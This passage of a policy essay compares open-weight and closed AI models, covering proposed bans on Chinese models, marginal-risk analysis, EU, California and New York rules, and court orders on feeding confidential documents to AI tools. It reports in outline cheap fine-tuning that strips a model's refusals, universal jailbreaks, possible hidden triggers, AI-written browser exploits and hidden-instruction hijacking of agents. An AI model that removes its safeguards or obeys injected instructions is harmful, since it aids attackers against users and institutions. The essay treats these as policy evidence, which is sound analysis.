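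A firm can try to train the slant out because it has the weights, but ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough. Jamestown cites a chatbot in Uganda whose developers fine-tuned Qwen-3 for a local language. It still repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The slant would matter far more in a history lesson than in a summary of a call about a lost key.

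The House report gives mixed evidence on how much companies depend on Chinese models. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash, which had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, told the committees that replacing one of them could take up to six months because it was part of a larger system. It could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer raises prices or if Beijing restricts exports, as China's draft rules would allow, though the company using it could lose access to the next version. The models are usually easier to remove than Huawei's equipment but harder to find, because a company can rename and adapt a model until nobody recognises it.

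The chairmen's most alarming evidence concerns attackers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that includes CAISI, called the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. Bot Mutiny gives the report's estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also point to break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This evidence gives banks good reason to improve their defences. It is a weak reason to stop Airbnb from using the weights to summarise support calls, because a ban on American companies would not take the weights away from a criminal who has already downloaded them.

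### How broad a ban should be

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the House report's 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. Unlike the measures in Italy, South Korea and Berlin, this ban would apply even to a local copy of a model that sends no data to anyone.

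The chairmen accept that running a model locally, unlike using an app, mostly solves the problem of data going to China. They propose the ban anyway because of the risks that remain. This seems reasonable for a power grid, since testers can't rule out a hidden trigger, a failure could be disastrous, and the operator can afford a different model. A rule based on where a model comes from also spares officials from inspecting how each contractor has set up its servers.

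A ban on a model is harder to enforce than it sounds. Before Composer 2's origin became public, a contractor could have bought Cursor without knowing that it relied on a Chinese model. The chairmen therefore also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without something like it, a ban would mainly catch companies that are honest about what they use.

A narrower rule could forbid sending official data to services in China and require tests before anyone gives a local model access to sensitive systems. This would still allow low-risk uses, such as a university studying R1's censorship on its own machines or an agency summarising public comments offline. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recommends measures that could support such a rule, including that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release and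 set out how cloud companies should test models from untrusted developers. The drawback is that someone would have to test every new version.

A broad rule could also push people towards the riskier product. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes the danger of tampered models from that of apps that send data to China. It warns that extra compliance work can drive developers to less regulated alternatives, possibly including services hosted in China. If a startup finds it troublesome to download a Chinese model through an American site that screens for tampering, it might use the model maker's API instead, which would send its customers' data abroad. This is less of a worry with federal contractors, whom the government can audit, than with private companies in general.

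Governments can also restrict a developer rather than its products. In July 2026 Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* predicted that the Trump administration would add some Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. Zhipu is already on it. The listing limits what Americans may send to Zhipu, but it does not by itself forbid them from downloading and running weights Zhipu has published.

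Unlike the app measures, the House proposal would need to define "Chinese-developed." If the term covers every descendant of a Chinese model, including Composer 2, a contractor may have to trace several generations of adaptation, often without records. If it covers only models that Chinese companies release themselves, the proposal would not cover Composer 2, even if Composer 2 had inherited a hidden flaw.

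## Does open or closed status show how dangerous a model is?

The House chairmen would restrict models partly by where they come from. Others judge a model by how its developer released it, but disagree about which kind of release deserves more suspicion. The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for models under open-source licences, while many safety researchers treat downloadable weights as the main danger because nobody can recall them once they are released. Still others think a model's capabilities matter much more than how people access it.

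These positions conflict less if one separates how much harm someone could do with a model from how well anyone could stop them. Making the weights downloadable mainly affects the ability to stop misuse. A weak model that anyone can download is probably less dangerous than a powerful one on a poorly guarded hosted service, but if two models are equally capable, the downloadable one is harder to control.

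### Marginal risk

People can already find dangerous information in libraries, on websites and through hosted chatbots, so a new model that repeats it may add little risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond the harm people could already do with closed-weight models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of this method.

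According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 recently turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public before users received them, so an attacker could work backwards from each fix to a flaw that users still had.

| Step | Applied to the Firefox attacks |
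|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal uses GLM-5.3 to attack people whose browsers don't have the fix yet |
| Assess the risk without open-weight models | Skilled hackers can already work out a flaw from its fix, and some could use a hosted model |
| Assess existing defences | Firefox's maker, Mozilla, sends out updates |
| Give evidence of the added risk | Six working attacks at roughly $1,000 each |
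| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | What a human expert would charge, and how many criminals would try |

The $1,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the same work costs with a human expert or a hosted model. Such comparisons were often missing in 2024 too. Kapoor and colleagues thought the marginal risk of open-weight models was low in some cases, but found too little research to say how much risk the models added in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. This lack of research is sometimes a reason to delay new restrictions, but it doesn't show that the models are safe.

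How dangerous a model appears can depend on what it is compared with. Compared with a library, GLM-5.3 adds a great deal to what a novice hacker can do. Compared with a more advanced hosted model, it may seem to add nothing, but only if the hosted model would help the hacker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

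Marginal risk is also a poor measure when developers release models one after another. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models. That comparison was sensible for one release, but if every later developer compares its model only with the one before it, ten small increases could add up to a large one. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do without any AI model.

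### What the American government concluded in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied powerful open-weight models for the Biden administration. In July 2024 it recommended that the government monitor them for risks but not restrict the weights of "currently available systems" (NTIA, 2024). According to Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency based this recommendation on a marginal risk analysis, which excluded risks common to all AI.

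NTIA made its advice conditional. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. NTIA was judging the models of mid-2024, so anyone who cites its report today as a finding that open-weight models are safe is applying that judgement to much stronger models.

Models' hacking skills have changed the most since then. UK AISI wrote that two closed-weight models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps it had measured since testing began in 2023. It did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are the kind of evidence that NTIA thought the government should collect.

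American policy has changed less than the models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed-weight models, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open-weight ones. This seems backwards, since a review before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. Government testers at CAISI do examine some open-weight models separately. They judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed-weight American models.

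### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed-weight ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed-weight model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

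The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes the weights of a better model, so a single figure can mislead. Epoch AI, using a different index, gave an average of four months for January to May 2026.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 further behind in hacking than open-weight models are in general. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar work.

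None of these figures measures whether a skill is dangerous. If the leading closed-weight model can't help anyone build a weapon, an open-weight model one day behind it can't either. If the leading model is very dangerous, an open-weight model six months behind it may still be dangerous.

UK AISI's tests measure more directly what the models can do. In one, a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would presumably be harder to attack. A long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did worse. An attacker who can run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run may not need the best model, at least for attacks where a second try has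 a real chance of working.

### What withholding the weights does not prevent

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent people from misusing it through the hosted service. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed-weight models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. Once the provider learns of a jailbreak, it can block it for all users, but until then an attacker gets much of what a downloaded model would offer.

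An employee or intruder may also be able to copy or leak a model's weights, as someone did with Stable Diffusion. A secret theft gives the model to fewer people than publication does, but those people are more likely to be hostile. Researchers and defenders don't get access, and the developer may not know that it has lost control of the weights.

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights by training another model on the hosted service's answers. Developers call this distillation, and the House chairmen accuse Chinese companies of doing it. Making the copy takes money and skill, and it may be worse than the original. But it may also lack the original's safeguards, and its maker can publish its weights.

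Some models are never released to the public. A company may use such a model to write software or run experiments, and employees could misuse it, or it could cause damage if it has access to important systems. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. Outsiders usually know least about these models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so the true gap between closed-weight and open-weight models may be wider than in his figures.

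### The same weights released in three ways

Suppose a Canadian company trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for gpt-oss-120b. This much compute makes it a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but is only half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company could publish the weights under Apache 2.0, publish them under the non-commercial licence CC BY-NC, or keep them private and sell access through an API. Assume the Apache release also meets the Act's conditions on payment and published information.

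| | Apache 2.0 | CC BY-NC | API only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company prepare the two sets of documents and appoint an EU representative? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it have a copyright policy and publish a training summary? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can users remove safeguards from their own copies? | Yes | Yes | No, they have no copies |
| Can the company cut off a dangerous user? | No | No | Yes |
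| Does the company receive inputs from people who run the model? | No | No | Yes |

The two published files are identical. The non-commercial licence may stop a law-abiding shop from letting customers use the model, and this could prevent a few accidents, but a fraudster has no reason to obey it. Changing the licence therefore adds EU duties but barely changes the technical risk.

Moving from the non-commercial licence to the API doesn't change the duties in the table, but the company gains control over how people use the model, and users lose some privacy.

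EU lawmakers justified the exemption mainly on grounds of transparency and innovation and did not mean it to track danger, so this mismatch is not a serious fault. If the Canadian company had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Act would presume systemic risk, and the full duties would normally apply to all three versions.

The scheme's weaker part is its use of computing power to identify dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original GPT-4 of 2023, and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for its V3.2 of December 2025. GPT-4 is above the Act's threshold and V3.2 is below it, yet V3.2 scores about 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. For comparison, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but if the weights are downloadable, it may not notice the model until people have already downloaded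 them.

### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought New York's law into line with California's. The final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

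| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules for open-weight or open-source models | None | None |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
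| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Exception for academic research | None | Accredited colleges and universities in New York |

Under both laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both downloads and API access, whatever the licence. Before or at deployment, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The laws define catastrophic risk roughly as a serious risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or other grave crime, or loss of control.

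The same wording still affects open and closed developers differently. Large developers must explain how they secure "unreleased model weights", but this duty stops applying to an open-weight model once its weights are released. One type of reportable incident is an unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. A developer that publishes weights under Apache 2.0 has authorised everyone to modify them, so this provision would rarely apply. The developer would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised, if it learned of the harm.

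It might well not find out. The laws define a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train a model with that much computing power. A person who downloads such a model and cheaply removes its safeguards probably doesn't qualify, and neither does a company that only hosts it. New York's governor recognized part of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memorandum, which would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident involving a model that an outsider had modified. The reporting section of the final text has no such clause.

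Both laws contain a limited version of marginal risk. A developer need not count the risk from information its model gives out if people can get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a book or website. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that an earlier model gives the same answers. This avoids the problem of many small additions, at least for information, but it doesn't settle how to assess a model that carries out a cyberattack itself.

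Many open-weight models fall outside both laws anyway because they are below the computing threshold. Epoch AI estimates that several open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026 took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a twentieth of the American threshold. Even Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which is just over the EU's threshold, is far below the American one. The California Legislature acknowledged that models less advanced than the leading ones might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

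Congress may replace both laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials could block a hosted model at any time, but they would need to block an open-weight model before the developer published the weights.

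### The case for exemptions

People who want lighter rules for open-source or open-weight models point first to developers who would struggle under stricter ones. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves offline on East African farmers' phones. Mozilla thinks none of these developers could have rented what they needed. A requirement to write long risk assessments could stop projects like these while barely affecting Google.

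The innovation argument also applies to people who only adapt existing weights, as NTIA recognised, and to those who defend against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt (The Next Web).

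Publishing a model's weights improves transparency because outsiders can test the model more thoroughly, but this benefit is easy to exaggerate. Mozilla, which supports open-source AI, examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires. An exemption would be easier to justify if developers had to supply this information as well as the weights.

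Protecting innovation is a good reason to exempt small developers and weak models from regulatory duties, whatever their licence, but it doesn't justify letting a large company release a powerful model without testing it first. The company can afford the tests and can't undo the release. California and New York follow this principle more closely than the AI Act does below its systemic-risk level, because they set duties by computing power and revenue. Suppose a community project trained a small general-purpose model and barred outside companies from using it, to keep control of the community's own language. The project would have no duties under either state law, but in the EU it would lose the open-source exemption because of that restriction.

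## Replacing the two words with named properties

A rule can state the property its author cares about instead of using a licence as a proxy for transparency or innovation, as the EU exemption does. A federal judge in Colorado tried this in March 2026, after both sides in a lawsuit had proposed wording to her.

### The clause in *Morgan v. V2X*

Archie Morgan, who has no lawyer, is suing his former employer V2X for discrimination. A protective order already covered documents that either side marked confidential, such as personnel records and trade secrets, but it did not mention AI. Both sides appeared to be using AI. V2X asked the court to restrict the use of AI with confidential documents and to make Morgan name his AI tool.

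In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell rejected both sides' drafts. Morgan's would have required a "secure, closed-circuit environment" and ruled out providers whose terms let them train on the documents or have staff review them. Braswell thought "closed-circuit" dealt with break-ins, not with what a provider might do with the text, and she found the rest too limited and vague. V2X's draft barred software that would transmit confidential information, unless the user could delete the information and had checked any other company that would receive it. She preferred this draft but called it over-engineered, because V2X seemed to have written it around its own contracts with AI providers.

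Under her clause, nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract binds the provider in three ways:

- It may not store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
- It may not disclose inputs to anyone else, unless the service can't work otherwise and the recipient accepts equally protective duties.
- It must let the user delete the information on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. The lawyer Joel Bush considers this the best default for complex civil cases because enterprise contracts often contain similar promises (Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*).

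The clause is much easier to apply than "closed-circuit", but it doesn't stop a provider's own staff from reading the documents, which Morgan's draft would have prevented. A strict reader could also take the words "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model" to forbid all storage. The clause probably forbids only storage for training, because the right to delete on request makes sense only if the provider may store something. On that reading, a work account with Copilot Chat could qualify even though Microsoft retains the prompts.

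### Why ChatGPT was private enough for one purpose

Braswell also had to decide whether work product protection covered Morgan's own use of AI. She held that it can protect people without lawyers, and that using a public chatbot does not automatically waive it. She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through another company, and that nobody thinks Gmail users have all given up all confidentiality. She cited rulings that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails and phone location records that a company holds.

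She acknowledged that those rulings concern government searches, so they support her only by analogy. She added that the case for privacy is arguably stronger with chatbots, because their makers design them to win users' trust and draw out sensitive information. That explains why people expect privacy, but it doesn't affect what a provider may do with their text. Her argument was better when she applied the test from *Warner* and concluded that V2X was very unlikely to obtain Morgan's chats without a court order or similar legal process.

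Consumer ChatGPT was therefore private enough for Morgan's notes but not for V2X's documents. These answers are consistent because the notes need protection from an opponent, while the documents also need protection from the provider. A judge who had only classified ChatGPT as "open" might have given the same answer to both questions.

Morgan still had to name any tool he had used with confidential documents. He had not shown how naming it would reveal his strategy, and he appeared to have uploaded some of V2X's material already.

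Braswell admitted that her clause would rule out most or all free and cheap AI tools, and that this disadvantages people without lawyers. An enterprise account may cost too much for them, or be available only to organisations. She warned the parties against marking too many documents confidential and noted that Morgan could still use AI for other work. But he can't use an affordable chatbot to search the confidential documents, the task for which a person facing a corporate legal team might need it most.

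### When no provider receives the documents

Suppose Morgan downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and ran it on his own computer. Nobody else would receive V2X's documents. But the clause covers any tool based on a large language model, and allows such a tool only if "the AI provider" is under contract. OpenAI would have promised Morgan nothing about his inputs, because it would never receive them. Read literally, the clause bars the model, and Morgan would have no contract to keep as proof.

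The clause allows a local model if it is read for its purpose. Braswell wrote that confidential information must not "be entrusted to platforms" without contractual safeguards, and Morgan would not be entrusting it to anyone. The risks Braswell described all come from services that collect and store data. This reading is better, and forbidding a free tool that could reduce the disadvantage Braswell regretted would be perverse. Morgan should still ask Braswell before relying on this reading, since V2X could argue for the literal one. V2X's own draft would have caused less trouble here, because it restricted software that transmits information or gives others access to it, and a local model doesn't have to do either.

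No court appears to have ruled on this question, but other protective orders contain relevant wording. Bush collects several from 2025 and early 2026. *A.I. Protective Order—Again* (Berman, 2026) quotes newer ones from New York, including one in *Pujas v. BDO*. *Consider Secure or Closed AI Systems* (Nelson Mullins, 2026) describes another New York order, in *Velez v. OnePlus*.

| Order | Main condition for using AI with confidential material | May a party use a local open-weight model? |
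|---|---|---|
| *Fiorito*, Minnesota | None, because it bans uploads to any generative AI platform | No, on Bush's reading |
| *Jackson* and *Hernandez*, Washington state | Nobody keeps rights to the data without agreeing to be covered by the order | Probably, since no outsider gets any rights |
| *Jeffries*, Kansas | Notice to the other side, a secure environment, limits on training, deletion at the end | Yes, if it meets these conditions |
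| *Morgan*, Colorado | A contract binds the provider | Unclear |
| *Pujas*, New York | A licensed enterprise-grade platform and a written agreement binding the provider | Probably not without the other side's consent or a court order |
| *Velez*, New York | Safeguards against outside access and training for others | Yes, the order names "self-hosted language models" |

*Velez* comes closest to an answer, but Berman treats it as an agreed order, which the judge approved without having to decide a dispute about local models. The order also requires a good-faith belief that the platform "contractually prohibits" general training on the documents, and the licence for a downloaded model would not normally include such a prohibition. The order's specific permission for self-hosted models presumably prevails over this requirement.

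Named properties can also be ambiguous. Under an order in a Connecticut case about firefighters' gear, confidential material in an AI tool should not be on "public cloud servers" or be used to train public models, according to Mealey's *PFAS Protective Order Sets Protocol For Confidentiality, Use Of Generative AI* (2026). A local model easily meets these conditions. An enterprise tool may not, because engineers use "public cloud" to mean computers that companies such as Microsoft rent to many customers, even if each customer's data is kept private.

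Braswell's clause needs only one more sentence, saying that no provider contract is required if the tool runs on computers the party controls and sends inputs to no one else. The party would still have to keep those computers secure and return or destroy the documents when the existing order requires it.

### New South Wales uses both methods in one document

The Supreme Court of New South Wales first issued its practice note on generative AI in November 2024, and the state's District Court adopted and reprinted it. Paragraph 9 of the District Court's first reprint flatly banned lawyers from entering certain material into any generative AI program. The ban covered subpoenaed documents, information under suppression orders, and documents the other side had been compelled to hand over.

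The court replaced this paragraph in January 2025, before the note took effect, in response to issues raised with the Chief Justice, as the Supreme Court of NSW (2025) explained. The new paragraph 9A of the District Court of NSW's *District Court General Practice Note 2* (2024) allows such material if the person responsible is satisfied that it will stay within the platform's controlled environment, that the supplier is under confidentiality restrictions, that nobody will train a model on it, and that it will be used only for that case. Lawyers can therefore use a suitable tool to summarise subpoenaed documents, which the ban would have prevented. But the condition about the supplier creates the same difficulty as in *Morgan*, because the developer of a downloaded model usually owes the user no confidentiality.

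The court kept the labels elsewhere in the note. Paragraph 4 applies the note to both "closed-source and open-source" models, a point that Chief Justice Andrew Bell repeated to critics (Neilson (2024), in *‘Not a substitute’*). The labels do no harm there, since the note covers every model regardless of its label. But an expert who wants permission to draft a report with AI must tell the court whether the program is "closed-source or open-source" or has privacy or confidentiality settings.

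An expert using consumer ChatGPT would correctly answer "closed-source", and one using a local copy of DeepSeek's R1 would probably answer "open-source". A judge who understood the words as the *Munir* tribunal did would wrongly worry about the second expert instead of the first. The question about settings helps, but the court could simply ask who will receive the documents and what the recipients may do with them.

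Bell (2025) invited submissions on the note by 18 December 2025, and the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed the note in May 2026.

### Grading the parts of a release

The Model Openness Framework, a grading scheme from a Linux Foundation group, applies a similar method to the components that developers release. It checks separately whether each component of a model, including the weights, training code, training data and documentation, is available under a suitable open licence, then puts the model in one of three classes. The lowest, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. "Open Tooling" adds code, such as training and testing code, and "Open Science" adds the training data and a full research paper.

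DeepSeek's R1 can qualify for the lowest class at most, because the company has withheld the training data and some of the code. It qualifies for that class only if DeepSeek's thin description of the data counts as adequate documentation. Cohere's Command A doesn't qualify for any class because its licence forbids commercial use. The list of components is more useful than the class, since a hospital worried about training data and a start-up worried about commercial rights would look at different entries. If people quote only the class, "Open Model" will add another meaning to the word "open".

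The framework covers only what developers release, so a lawyer can't use it to find out whether a provider keeps prompts. Solaiman's gradient of release has the same limit. A buyer would need a separate list for the service's terms.

### Three rules rewritten

The *Munir* headnote warns lawyers against putting confidential documents into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT", because this places them on the internet. A more accurate version could read:

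A lawyer who puts a client's confidential documents into a hosted AI service is likely to breach confidentiality, and may lose privilege, unless the client has given informed consent or a contract requires the provider to keep the documents confidential. The contract should forbid training on the documents and require deletion on request. Lawyers should check the terms for their exact product and account type.

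Solicitors would still keep client letters out of consumer ChatGPT, but they would no longer be told that "open source" means unsafe. The word "hosted" excludes local models from the warning, so the tribunal would not need to rule on them. The rewrite also changes the stated law from "waives privilege" to "may lose privilege". That change is a legal judgement, and it seems justified because nobody argued the point before the tribunal.

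The next example is a fictional city council whose procurement rule reads "The council will not use open AI." Staff could take this to ban OpenAI's products, public chatbots or downloadable models. If the council mainly wants to protect residents' data, it could write:

> Staff may enter personal or confidential data into an AI tool only if:
> (a) the tool runs on computers the council controls and sends no data outside them; or
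> (b) a contract forbids the supplier from training on the data, limits who may receive it, and sets a date for deletion.
>
> Before approving a tool that can read email or run programs, the IT department must test whether it follows instructions hidden in documents and web pages.

Consumer ChatGPT and DeepSeek's app would fail the data conditions. ChatGPT Enterprise could meet them under the right contract, and R1 on the council's own server would meet them automatically. The test addresses the hijacking risk that remains when an agent runs locally.

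For a licence-based exemption, suppose a country copies the EU's approach and excuses developers from filing documentation if they release a model under an open-source licence. A version based on the reasons for the exemption could read:

> A developer need not file information that it has already published free of charge.
> A developer with annual revenue below [amount] need not file the documentation, unless its model exceeds [level of capability].
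> Neither exception removes a duty to test a model before release.

Cohere could then publish the information and keep its non-commercial licence, and the community project would be exempt because it is small. Meta would have to file whatever it had not published about Muse Glimmer, despite the Apache licence. One drawback is that officials can read a licence in minutes, but would need much longer to compare a developer's publications with a list of required information. Another is that the country would lose a way to encourage licences that permit commercial reuse. If it still wants to encourage them, it can make commercial reuse a separate condition and give the reason.

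### The case for the short words

People use "open" and "closed" because the words usually work. If a partner tells a trainee not to put client files into an "open" tool, the trainee will avoid consumer ChatGPT without knowing anything about weights. The rewritten headnote takes longer to read and requires the trainee to check a contract. Bush makes a similar point about Minnesota's total ban. He thinks it is almost impossible to break unknowingly because nobody has to interpret a provider's terms, and he recommends it for cases involving people without lawyers. Morgan, by contrast, would have to work out whether an AI company's terms satisfy Braswell.

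This is a good argument for short instructions, but they don't have to use "open" and "closed". A firm's lawyers can check the properties once and give everybody else a list of approved products, which must name the edition of each. In *Orechovesky v. BNY*, which Berman quotes, the parties agreed in advance on three tools, including the business editions of Gemini for Google Workspace, as long as nobody trains AI systems on the other side's data. One day later, the *Velez* order in the same court listed "Google Gemini" among prohibited platforms without saying which edition.

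Context also often makes the meaning clear. Nobody at the *Munir* hearing was thinking about downloadable weights, and readers who know the case can work out what the judges meant. Confusion arises when people summarise a rule for others. Everlaw's *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Bar on Open-Loop AI Tools* introduces the Kansas decision with a remark about protecting client data "in the age of these open-source AI tools". Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* sensibly recommends concrete safeguards, but it presents "a secure, closed-circuit environment" as part of Braswell's distinction between tools, although the phrase comes from the proposal she rejected.

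The judge in *Jeffries* said what she meant by "closed AI Tools", so the label does little harm inside that order. But Judge Katharine Parker's model order for New York cases, revised in June 2026, forbids some uses of "open system" AI and permits private "closed system" tools without defining either phrase (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Proposed Protective Order* (2026)). The ban is still fairly clear, because it describes tools that transmit confidential information or let unauthorised people see it. The permission has no such description, so parties who start from the form will copy into their own cases the uncertainty about which tools are permitted.

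Lists of products seem to go out of date faster than lists of properties. V2X's draft and the New South Wales note both named Google's Bard, which Google had already renamed Gemini. Among properties, technical ones are the most likely to go out of date. *Orechovesky* gives particular encryption standards and security certificates as examples, and these will need updating long before a ban on training does.

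Providers can also follow the wording of a list but defeat its purpose. A company that promises not to "train" on documents might still use them for "product improvement". The *Pujas* order prevents this by forbidding the provider to use the data for anything except the service the customer is paying for. One broad limit is harder to evade than a long list of forbidden uses. Long lists also tend to go unenforced. *Orechovesky* sets seven requirements for AI tools, but a party that proposes a new tool has to verify only the first four.

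### How to find out whether definitions help

The argument for named properties rests on examples, and nobody appears to have measured whether they lead to fewer mistakes. An experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several hundred lawyers and procurement officers the same descriptions of tools, such as consumer ChatGPT, the same service with training switched off, an enterprise account and a local copy of gpt-oss. Half would apply a rule that used "open" and "closed", and half would apply one that named the properties. The rule's author would record the intended answers beforehand. The researchers would then count the unsafe tools people allowed and the safe tools they refused, and time each decision.

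People using the labels will probably make few mistakes about consumer ChatGPT and many about local models. The case for rewriting would be much weaker if they made no more mistakes overall than the group using the longer rule, or if that group often misread contracts. A third group with only a list of approved products might make fewer mistakes than either, at least about tools on the list.

Researchers could use court records as a check outside the laboratory. They could compare cases under Parker's form with similar cases under orders that define their terms, and count how often parties go back to the judge to ask whether a tool is allowed. They would need to adjust for case size and whether both sides had lawyers. A low count would not prove that people understood an order, since a party may upload documents to the wrong tool without anybody noticing. Researchers could strengthen the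 study by also asking the parties which tools they had used and checking those tools' terms.
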